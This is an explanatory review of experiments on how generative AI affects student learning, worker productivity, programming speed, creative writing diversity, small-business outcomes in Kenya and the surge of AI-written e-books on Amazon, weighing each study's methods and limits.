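Several other trials found that students learned more with AI. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes one by the physics lecturer Gregory Kestin and his colleagues. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on a World Bank programme in Nigeria. Two more trials are among the largest so far. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested an AI tutor called Medly on pupils preparing for GCSE science exams, and *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Python programming course in Taipei.

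| Trial | Students in the results | What the AI group had | What the comparison group had | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, in KQED | under 200 | One physics lesson with an AI tutor | The usual class | close to 1 |
| Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues | 759 | Twelve after-school English sessions over six weeks | No extra sessions | 0.24 in English |
| GCSE science, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* | 644 | Medly | Usual revision | 0.33 |
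| Taipei, Chung and colleagues | 770 | Five months with a chatbot and problems chosen to suit each student | The same chatbot and a fixed list of problems | 0.15 |

The gains in the last column measure different things because the comparison groups differ so much. The Taipei trial tested software that picks the next problem to suit each student, partly by analysing their chats. The software helped students do better in a written exam without AI, but the trial doesn't measure the effect of the chatbot itself, since everyone had it.

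In Nigeria, pupils in the programme worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, starting from prompts designed to make it teach instead of giving answers, while teachers walked round and kept them on task. They then took a pen-and-paper test. They also did better in their school's ordinary English exam, by 0.21 standard deviations, although it covered the whole year's work. This is encouraging because programmes often raise scores only on tests built around them. But the pupils had up to 18 extra hours of English, so some of their gain may have come from the extra time.

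The Nigerian result has weak points too. Only 64% of the pupils offered the programme and 50% of the comparison group took the final test. De Simone and colleagues still found a gain under cautious assumptions about the missing pupils. But when they left out the largest school, the gain on the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills, fell from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations. They equate the six weeks to between 1.5 and 2 years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is high partly because pupils normally learn little in a year. They also project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations over a full school year, assuming that every further session would help as much as the earlier ones.

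Harvard's comparison was more demanding because the usual class used "active learning" rather than a lecture: students solve problems together and a lecturer gives feedback. Kestin's team randomly assigned students to that class or to an AI tutor in their dorm rooms, then swapped the groups for the next topic. Judging by brief tests before and after each lesson, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. In a later talk, Miller and Kestin described gains "approaching a standard deviation".

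That is a very large effect, but it comes from two lessons at one of the world's most selective universities, with tests straight afterwards. Staff scheduled the dorm sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so students could not put them off. Kestin would use the tutor to introduce topics before class. He told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report that it looked helpful with basic homework problems but not advanced ones.

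In the GCSE trial, pupils with Medly averaged 13.95 marks, while the others averaged 11.39. But 31% of the pupils who took the first test never took the second, and more of the comparison group dropped out, which could have distorted the gap in either direction.

*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors for adults preparing for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools, and found equal gains in both groups. The study had no group that practised alone, so it can't show how much either kind of tutor added to the practice. If the tutoring did help, the result is good news for people who can't afford a human tutor.

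*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) challenges the Turkish result more directly. Some students were allowed to use AI in a learning session and others were not. Students without AI improved from 31% to 56% on a test of the material. Those with AI scored 7.2 points higher than that, though they did not rate their own knowledge any higher. The advantage had faded by a later test. Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, so part of their early gain may not have been learning.

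### Less practice and less persistence

The hopeful view depends on people using AI to do things they couldn't do before, as programmers often do when they work with an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code). In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software engineers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with a library they hadn't used before. Half could use an AI assistant that would write all the code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

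According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most when they check code written by AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Anthropic calls this a 17% drop, the same figure as in the Turkish study, but the drop was 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. The loss was 0.74 standard deviations, nearly four times the loss in the Turkish study. With only 52 people in the study, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

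Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions to see how people used the assistant. Twelve engineers relied on it to write or fix their code, and they averaged 33% on the quiz. Another twelve asked it about concepts or had it explain the code, and they averaged 69%, about the same as those who worked by hand. The engineers chose their own approach, and the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions, so the gap doesn't establish that asking for explanations protects learning.

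In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in 1,222 adults. In the first of three experiments, people worked on 12 practice problems with fractions, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then on three more without help. Those who had been given GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. Part of that gap arose because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed weak participants who had worked alone but not those who had copied the chatbot's answers.

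The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions first. Former AI users solved 71% of the last problems and the others 77%, a smaller gap than before but still unlikely to be chance. The evidence that people gave up sooner is weaker. In the first experiment, former AI users skipped 20% of the last problems and the others 11%, but in the second the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants earned the same whether or not they solved anything, so they had less reason to persist than a pupil in an exam.

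A much smaller study received far more attention. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes later.

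Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that scientists warned against reading too much into these results. In *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that it needed about 159 participants. Only 18 returned for the last session, in which ChatGPT users wrote unaided. The critics also point out that weaker connectivity doesn't necessarily mean less thinking, and that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without clearly explaining how they guarded against false positives.

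The ChatGPT users' trouble quoting their essays is easier to explain, because people remember sentences they wrote better than sentences a chatbot wrote for them. It suggests that these users composed less of their essays, but it doesn't show that they had become worse at writing. The project's page, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calls the findings preliminary.

### Hints, teachers and work done alone

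Giving hints instead of answers seems to prevent much of the harm. In Turkey, the hint-giving chatbot removed almost all of the loss, but it also had the correct solutions, so the hints may not be the only reason. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had started out about equally skilled, but people had again chosen how to use the chatbot.

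It is less certain that hints are better than no AI. In *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of undergraduates learning statistics, students who used a guided chatbot averaged 70% on the final exam, while those who used an unrestricted chatbot and those who used none both averaged 56%. The gap could be due to chance, and the study grouped students by how they had actually used AI. The Harvard trial is still the best evidence that a hint-giving tutor can beat good teaching.

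A teacher's presence doesn't guarantee learning either. The Turkish classes had a teacher and another staff member in the room, who made sure that pupils didn't open other websites, but pupils with the plain chatbot still copied answers. Nigerian teachers had a more active role, with training, suggested prompts and follow-up questions. That may have helped a lot, but every pupil in the programme had such a teacher, so the trial can't separate the teacher's contribution from Copilot's.

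Another way to keep a person involved is to have the AI advise a human tutor, who decides what to tell the child. *LLM Support for Tutors* describes a trial in which 66% of pupils whose tutors had AI advice passed the test at the end of a lesson, compared with 62% of those whose tutors had no AI. Pupils of the lowest-rated tutors gained the most. End-of-year exam results did not improve significantly.

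Students also seem to learn more when they have to produce something themselves before AI responds. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) followed 148 undergraduates who were given access at different times to an AI system for writing mathematical proofs. Students with earlier access did better on homework but not in the exam. Those who used the system's chatbot more did worse in the exam, but those who made more use of a tool that commented on their own draft proofs did not. Less confident students used both tools more, so a lack of confidence alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

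The Taipei course made it hard for students to avoid the work. Its chatbot withheld answers until a student had made a real effort, the site blocked copying and pasting, and students had to solve a problem correctly before moving on. An ordinary chatbot imposes none of these conditions unless the user asks for them.

### Why the average of many studies can mislead

Reviews that pool many experiments tend to report that chatbots help students learn. Chung and colleagues examined one such meta-analysis of 51 studies, published between November 2022 and February 2025, that found a positive average effect. Of the 44 studies that measured learning performance, 31 lasted eight weeks or less. The typical group had 35 to 37 students. Results from small studies vary more by chance, and those showing large gains are more likely to be published.

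The average also depends on whether students still had AI when they took the test. In the Turkish experiment, the plain chatbot raised scores by about 0.5 standard deviations while pupils could use it and lowered them by about 0.2 once they couldn't. A meta-analysis would therefore count the experiment as a clear success if it used the practice scores and as a failure if it used the exam scores. Pooled results are informative about learning only if they separate scores earned with AI from scores earned without it.

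*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a newer meta-analysis, found no significant difference in results between short and long studies or between types of test. This is weak reassurance because the analysis may have included too few long studies to detect a difference, and it compared types of test rather than tests taken with and without AI. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), which reviews the research without reducing it to one average, concludes that AI tutors can teach under the right conditions, but finds far less evidence that students keep what they learned and can apply it elsewhere.

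### When nobody assigns the task

In most of these trials, someone else chose the chatbot, the task and the time. A pupil doing homework alone can choose between a tutor that makes her think and a chatbot that does the worksheet for her. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* cites a study in which long-term access to Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, did not by itself lead to much real tutoring.

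*PAUSE* (2026) cites some evidence on what students do when they choose for themselves, from an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a teaching program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other changes over the decade could have contributed. But one would expect this pattern if many of them copied answers, as the Turkish pupils did.

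The longest of these trials lasted five months, so none of them shows what happens to a child who has a chatbot throughout her schooling. Small losses could accumulate, because later maths builds on earlier maths, but doing badly in a supervised exam might also lead her to change how she studies. Researchers would struggle to find out even with a trial lasting years, because pupils in the group without AI could use ChatGPT at home.

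## What controlled experiments show about work and creative tasks

At work, the finished product usually matters more than whether anyone learned from making it. Experiments on work therefore let people use AI throughout the task, and measure how fast they finish and how good the result is.

### Why weaker workers gained most

Two early studies shaped what economists expect from AI at work. In one, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, 2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks like those in their own jobs, rewarded good work, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average. The quality of their writing rose by about 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move an average text from the 50th percentile to about the 67th. People who had written worst without ChatGPT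 improved the most.

The other study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The researchers compared workers who had the assistant with others who were still waiting. This is weaker evidence than random assignment, because managers may have had reasons to give some teams the assistant first. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. An earlier version (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found a 34% gain for novices and low-skilled workers and almost none for the most skilled. The best workers gave slightly worse service with the assistant.

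The researchers found signs that the assistant passed on the habits of the company's more skilled workers. New recruits would then get replies that an experienced colleague might have written, while experienced workers would get suggestions they didn't need.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) suggests a less flattering explanation for the writing trial: much of the levelling in simple writing tasks comes from "passive pasting", in which people submit AI text with little or no change. If two people who would score 3 and 5 out of 7 on their own both submit a chatbot's draft that scores 5.5, the weaker writer gains 2.5 points and the stronger one gains 0.5. Their scores are then equal, even though neither has become a better writer.

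In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested how far pasting could explain such gains. They asked 1,174 Argentine adults to reply to a fictional boss's email by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less. With an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, both groups improved, and the gap shrank to 0.139.

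Everyone then completed a follow-up without AI, in which they had to explain the cause of the problem and recall details of it. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.171 standard deviations, so at least some of them must have done more than paste. Heavy users wrote good emails even with little effort, but they did much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked at the task. The follow-up came minutes later and covered the same problem, so it doesn't show that anyone could solve a new one.

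Weaker workers also gained more in most other trials. Cruces and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and others with 758 management consultants, in which AI improved the weaker half's work by about 43% and the stronger half's by 17%. They also cite three field experiments by Cui and others with 4,867 software developers, in which an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks completed by 26% on average, and by more for less experienced developers.

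The exceptions tend to involve tasks that require judging the AI's output. In the consulting experiment, consultants who used AI on a task deliberately chosen to be beyond GPT-4 were about a fifth less likely to get the right answer, according to the summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). In a university debating competition that Cruces and colleagues cite, AI helped the stronger debaters more. They also cite an analysis of more than 160,000 software developers in which experienced developers got most of the benefit and beginners little, though that study did not assign AI at random.

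One explanation that fits these results is that AI brings people up to roughly its own standard when they can use its answer unchanged, but skill matters more when the answer may be wrong or needs adapting. If so, a person with an idea but little training should get the most help with tasks chatbots already do well, such as writing a polite complaint or building a simple website.

### Programmers who felt faster and were slower

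Some of the largest gains in early trials were in programming. In an experiment by Peng and others, developers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, built a basic web server 55.8% faster than developers without it. Web servers are a standard exercise, so Copilot's training data probably included many examples.

Field experiments use real work but often measure output by counting pieces of code, and a developer can split the same job into more pieces. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) used real work and avoided this problem. The researchers, from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The developers first listed 246 jobs that needed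 doing, which took about two hours each. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each job.

Jobs took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, although they had logged their own hours for each job and those records showed otherwise. Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

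This is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them, including those of the 61% of American chatbot users who told Pew that chatbots help their productivity. It is weaker evidence about programming in general, because these developers knew their code extremely well, the projects averaged more than a million lines, and only 44% had previously used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial.

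During 2025, many developers moved from assistants that suggest code to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. A minus sign in the table means that tasks took less time with AI.

| | First experiment | Second experiment, original developers | Second experiment, new developers |
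|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Plausible range | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speedup, but both ranges include a small slowdown. The true saving was probably larger, because the data lacked the developers and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay made refusing easier. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

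For example, suppose a developer has ten one-hour jobs, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save two hours out of ten, or 20%. If she keeps two of those four jobs out of the experiment, the researchers would measure a saving of one hour out of eight, or 12.5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on jobs that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers evidently had some idea of where AI would help, so keeping those jobs out of the experiment would hide part of its effect.

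Models have kept improving since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had AI, so the pilot measures the improvement between the two models rather than the total benefit of using AI. But it suggests that the 19% slowdown was specific to early 2025.

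Faster coding doesn't produce an equal increase in finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports on a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, in which AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. The time spent on other steps could explain the gap. For example, a team that spends 36% of its time writing code would release about 30% more if it wrote code 2.8 times as fast and its other work took as long as before.

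Some of those other steps may get slower. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed records from 718 firms and found that after firms adopted coding agents, reviewers took longer to check code and sent more of it back for changes. Neither study assigned AI at random, so selection could have affected both results. A hobbyist building a game for friends might get more of the benefit because she doesn't have to wait for a reviewer, but she also has nobody to catch her mistakes.

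### Better stories that are more alike

In the best-known experiment on creative writing, AI improved individual stories but made them more similar to each other. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no AI, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. All participants wrote the stories themselves.

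Another 600 people each read six stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI. They rated how novel each story was and how "useful", meaning how well it suited its audience and whether it could become a publishable book.

| | No AI | One AI idea available | Up to five AI ideas available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| Novelty, compared with no AI | | +5.4% | +8.1% |
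| Usefulness, compared with no AI | | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, compared with no AI | | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Readers also found stories written with access to AI ideas more enjoyable and more likely to contain a twist, but no funnier. The writers did not rate their own stories any higher when they had this access. People may therefore fail to notice when AI improves their creative work, so Pew's finding that only 43% of chatbot users say it helps their creativity may be an underestimate.

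Before writing, participants took a short creativity test in which they named ten words as different from each other as possible. Those who did well wrote good stories with or without AI. Among those who did badly, access to up to five AI ideas raised story scores by 10.7% for novelty and 11.5% for usefulness, which put them level with the more creative writers. The workplace trials found a similar levelling effect, and this result is some of the best experimental support for the hope that AI can make up for a lack of creative skill.

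To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser used software that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. Texts with similar content get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow and compare two texts by the angle between their arrows. If *a* and *b* are the two lists, the measure is the cosine of that angle:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

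To calculate the cosine, the researchers multiplied the two lists number by number, added up the results, and divided by the lengths of the two arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers compared each story with the average of all the other stories in its group and multiplied the cosine by 100.

The increase of 0.87 points out of 100 is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range between the most and least typical stories by people without AI. That range is narrow because short stories written for the same readers all score high on this measure. The increase is a modest shift towards the middle, and the stories were still far from identical.

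The AI ideas themselves seem to have caused it, because writers kept some of what GPT-4 gave them. Stories written without AI scored 82.9 for similarity to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. Stories by writers who could request one AI idea scored about 87.1. If they had requested it, their story was compared with the idea they received.

Stories can become better and more alike at the same time because readers judge them one by one. If six out of ten writers accept a chatbot's suggestion of a hidden map, someone who reads one of those six stories may well prefer it to what the writer would have come up with alone. An editor who reads all ten will find the idea repetitive.

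University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* describes a dilemma in which writers who learn that readers prefer their AI-assisted stories have a reason to use AI more, but the range of stories shrinks further if everyone does so. The experiment found this narrowing among people who took ideas from one model. Writers might converge less if they used different chatbots or gave a chatbot their own memories and interests to work with. Stories from the group with up to five AI ideas were slightly less alike than stories from the group with one, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

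It may also matter whether AI supplies the idea or the text. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes an experiment in which people used AI as a "ghostwriter" for much of the writing. Skilled creatives produced worse work this way, apparently because they stayed too close to the AI's text. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, where AI supplied only a starting point, the most creative writers did no worse with its help.

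### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested AI with 640 business owners in Kenya, whose trades ranged from farming and food to washing cars. From May to November 2023, a random half could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp, the country's main messaging app. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, 80% of the owners had never used generative AI. Those with access decided what to ask and whether to follow the advice, rather than completing an assigned task, so this trial is a closer test than most of whether access alone creates economic output.

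On average, the adviser had no significant effect on sales or profits. But businesses that had been doing well beforehand improved by just over 15%, while those that had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

The average effect may have been positive even though the trial found "no significant effect". If half the owners gained 15% and half lost 8%, the average change would be a gain of 3.5%. Small businesses' takings vary so much that a trial of this size could easily miss a gain that small. Total sales might have risen by more than 3.5%, since the stronger businesses presumably sold more to begin with.

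Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which advice the owners chose and how they carried it out. In a later article, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) explain that weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgment to filter them out. Cutting prices, for example, might help a café with empty tables but ruin one that barely covers its costs.

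AI helped the weakest workers most in customer support, but it seems to have hurt the weakest business owners in Kenya. A support worker can often send a suggested reply unchanged, and soon learns from the customer if it didn't help. A business owner has to decide which of several plausible suggestions suits her shop, and may not find out for months whether she chose well. Newer models probably give fewer misleading answers than GPT-4 did in 2023, but the only information they have about her customers and costs is still what she gives them.

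A later trial tested whether firms know what to use AI for. It put 515 start-ups through a three-month training programme and taught a random half how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. According to *Harvard INSEAD AI Training Experiment*, a blog post about the trial, both groups received the same AI tools, credits and technical training. The firms that saw the examples found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and had 1.9 times the revenue of the others. A few very successful firms can distort average revenue among start-ups, so the revenue figure may not hold elsewhere. Still, these firms clearly needed more than the tools, even though their founders had far more technical help than a Kenyan shopkeeper.

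AI may also change who starts a business, but these trials can't show that because everyone in them already had a business. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) links AI to more new firms, and smaller ones. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that the growth came mainly from people founding companies alone, and that high-quality ventures did not increase proportionally. Neither study randomly assigned AI. The results resemble the older pattern on TikTok, where many people post and a few make most of the videos.

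### What people do when nobody sets the task

Most of these trials measure how AI changes the work of people who have already agreed to do it. Doshi and Hauser had all the writers in their experiment write a story, and 88.4% of those who could request an AI idea did so.

The hopeful view depends a great deal on whether AI leads more people to write, and an experiment that assigns everyone a story can't detect that. Suppose 20 people in a town of 1,000 each write one story a year. If AI makes their stories 8% better, the town still has 20 stories, but if it also leads another 100 people to write one, the town has 120.

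Some evidence shows what people choose to do, though mostly in narrower settings. Participants who had used ChatGPT in Noy and Zhang's experiment were twice as likely as the others to be using it in their real jobs two weeks later, according to MIT's *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*. Noy expected it to save less time on the job, because people have to write the prompts and check the facts. But access doesn't guarantee use. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites research by Dillon and others in which average usage ranged from 6.3% at one firm to 75% at another.

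Open-source software is closer to free creation, since many contributors are volunteers who choose their own projects. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a study by Song and others in which GitHub Copilot increased participation and the amount of code contributed. These contributors were already programmers or close to it, so the result is little evidence about people who had never made software.

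*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with ordinary households, some of whom were offered a chatbot to help them appeal their property tax. About 78% of those offered it started a conversation. The offer raised the share who filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. If the offer affected only those who used the chatbot, it raised their filing rate by nearly 12 percentage points.

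Here access did lead people to produce something they would not otherwise have produced themselves, although some might have paid an agent to do it. The increase was smaller among less advantaged households, as one might expect after the Kenyan trial. But a tax appeal has an obvious reward and a form to fill in. This chatbot was designed to help people with their appeals, whereas an ordinary chatbot does not push them towards making anything in this way.

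In the learning trial *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, about 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so, most often to have a concept explained.

The broadest evidence on free use comes from browsing records rather than an experiment. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses records from more than 200,000 American households and concludes that those who adopted ChatGPT became more productive at tasks outside paid work and spent more leisure time online. *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* considers two explanations. ChatGPT may make leisure browsing more enjoyable, or it may let people finish chores sooner and use the spare time to browse. Either would support the sceptics' prediction of more consumption, but browsing records miss what people do away from the screen, such as using the spare time to paint or write in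 a notebook.

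## Books: three times as many titles, and how much they are read

The e-book market offers some evidence on whether AI leads more people to write. Anyone can publish a book on Amazon at almost no cost and without a publisher's approval. Amazon shows when each book came out, so researchers can compare how many books were published before and after ChatGPT's release. It also shows how many customers have rated each book, which gives a rough idea of how many bought or borrowed it. These data leave out writing that people don't publish.

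*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) covers the widest range of books. Reimers and Waldfogel published a first version in January and, after running an AI detector on some of the books, a substantially different one in May.

### From 100,000 new e-books a month to 300,000

Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of new English-language e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month between 2020 and mid-2022 to more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. They added up the monthly counts that Amazon's search page shows for all 30 categories.

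To estimate how many of these involved AI, they ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through a detector called Pangram. They counted a title as an AI book if the detector flagged any part of the preview. The last column below multiplies the total by the detected share.

| Year | New e-books | Share with AI text | Books without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | close to 0 | about 1.3 million |
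| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | about 1.4 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | about 1.2 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | about 1.5 million |

AI books account for about nine tenths of the growth between 2022 and 2025, while people went on publishing roughly as many books without AI as before. The detector found almost no AI text in books from 2020 to 2022, when there should have been hardly any, so it seldom flags human writing as AI. It may miss AI text that someone has rewritten, and the previews leave out later chapters, so the true share for 2025 could be higher than 53%.

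Growth was fastest in practical non-fiction. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, and 5.3 times as many self-help books. Romance roughly tripled, but literature and fiction grew by only about 30%. Much of the growth probably came from publishers looking for something to sell, since people who had always wanted to tell a story would presumably have written more novels and fewer travel guides.

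The number of titles is also a poor measure of how many people are writing. In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel collected every book in eight narrow subcategories, such as women sleuths and US travel. The tenth most prolific author in this collection published about 20 books a year until 2022 and more than 100 in 2025. One author had 456 titles, with 37 ratings in total.

Amazon said its internal metrics did not show that much growth, but would not share them, according to a New York Times report quoted by FlowingData (2026). The search page does have flaws. It rounds the totals for large categories, and its results for May 2024 were so odd that Reimers and Waldfogel left that month out. A book listed in several categories could also be counted more than once.

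The detector's results provide a rough check on the increase. If AI books accounted for all the growth since 2022, they would make up 58% of the 2025 total, close to the 53% that Pangram found. But if releases had only doubled, the expected share would be 50%, which is just as close. The check therefore supports a large increase but doesn't confirm its exact size.

Official registers show no surge in new books before 2025. US copyright registrations for books and similar works went from 152,000 in 2020 to 156,000 in 2024, with large swings in between. Bowker, which issues American ISBNs (the identification numbers for books), counted 2.74 million new books in 2023 and 2.37 million in 2024. But many people who self-publish e-books neither register a copyright nor apply for an ISBN. Publishers of AI books have even less reason to register a copyright, since American law protects AI text only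 if a human contributed enough of the expression.

Bowker's ISBN count of self-published titles rose nearly 40%, from 2.5 million in 2024 to more than 3.5 million in 2025, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. The 2024 figure exceeds the 2.37 million that Reimers and Waldfogel give for all new books that year, so the two counts must define a new book differently. But the increase makes it harder to argue that the boom is only a quirk of Amazon's search page.

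Future counts may depend more on Amazon's rules than on what people want to write. Rogelberg's *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (2026) gives the upload limit as three titles a day, which would let one account publish over 1,000 books a year. In November, Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) reported a new cap of two titles per format a week, or about 100 per format a year.

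### Many titles and few readers

Reimers and Waldfogel use "quality" to mean whatever leads people to buy a book, and they measure it mainly by the number of ratings. A book from 2020 has had longer to collect ratings than one from 2025, so they checked each book twice, about two months apart, to see how quickly ratings build up at each age. They then projected each book's total six years after release. For example, if books of a certain age typically have half their six-year total, a book of that age with 20 ratings counts as having 40.

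Ratings are an imperfect stand-in for reading. In an older set of e-books, the correlation between ratings and estimated sales (both in logarithms) reached 0.6 after about seven months, where 1 is a perfect match. That data ends in 2022, so it can't show whether readers of AI books are as likely as other readers to leave a rating. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore also looked at Amazon's sales ranks, and AI books did worse on those too, though neither ratings nor sales ranks show whether anyone finished the books.

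Most new books attract very little interest, with or without AI. More than half of the roughly 330,000 books in the main sample, from 2020 to 2025, had no ratings by April 2026.

The average number of ratings per book fell after 2022, but other changes in the market could have contributed. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore also compared categories where the number of releases grew quickly with those where it grew slowly. Ratings per book fell further in the fast-growing categories. They estimate that doubling the number of releases in a category is associated with about 35% fewer ratings for a typical new book.

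The average number of ratings per book fell mainly because AI books, which people read less, made up a growing share of the total. Books without AI text received about as many ratings as before. The average could also have fallen if the new books were as good as the old ones, because the same readers would be spread over more titles, but then books without AI text would probably have received fewer ratings too.

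The researchers also ranked the books in each category and month by ratings. In the January version, the top 100 were no more popular than before, but the next thousand were. For example, the 500th most popular romance of a month in 2025 would tend to have more readers than the 500th of a month in 2021. In the revised version, the improvement begins at about 200th place.

These are modest successes. The January version of Reimers and Waldfogel estimates that the median book in 100th place sells 686 copies over five years, including loans through Amazon's subscription service, and the median book in 1,000th place sells 57.

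### Weak books or weak authors?

AI books received 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same month and category, and scored 0.2 stars lower. AI may make books worse, or the people who use it may be less popular authors to begin with. To separate these explanations, Reimers and Waldfogel looked at authors who had published books both with and without AI text.

| Release year | Shortfall in ratings, AI books against all others | Shortfall against the same author's other books |
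|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89% | 35% |
| 2025 | 78% | 29% |

Well over half of the gap therefore comes from differences in who uses AI. More than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contain AI text, compared with about 10% of books by returning authors. Among returning authors, the less successful ones use AI more.

AI may not account for all of the smaller gap that remains. An author who writes one novel with care and then quickly produces a sequel with ChatGPT probably puts less effort into every part of the sequel. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the narrowing of this gap to better technology, but the change from 35% to 29% is well within the margin of error. The overall gap narrowed more clearly, and most of that narrowing seems to come from better authors taking up AI.

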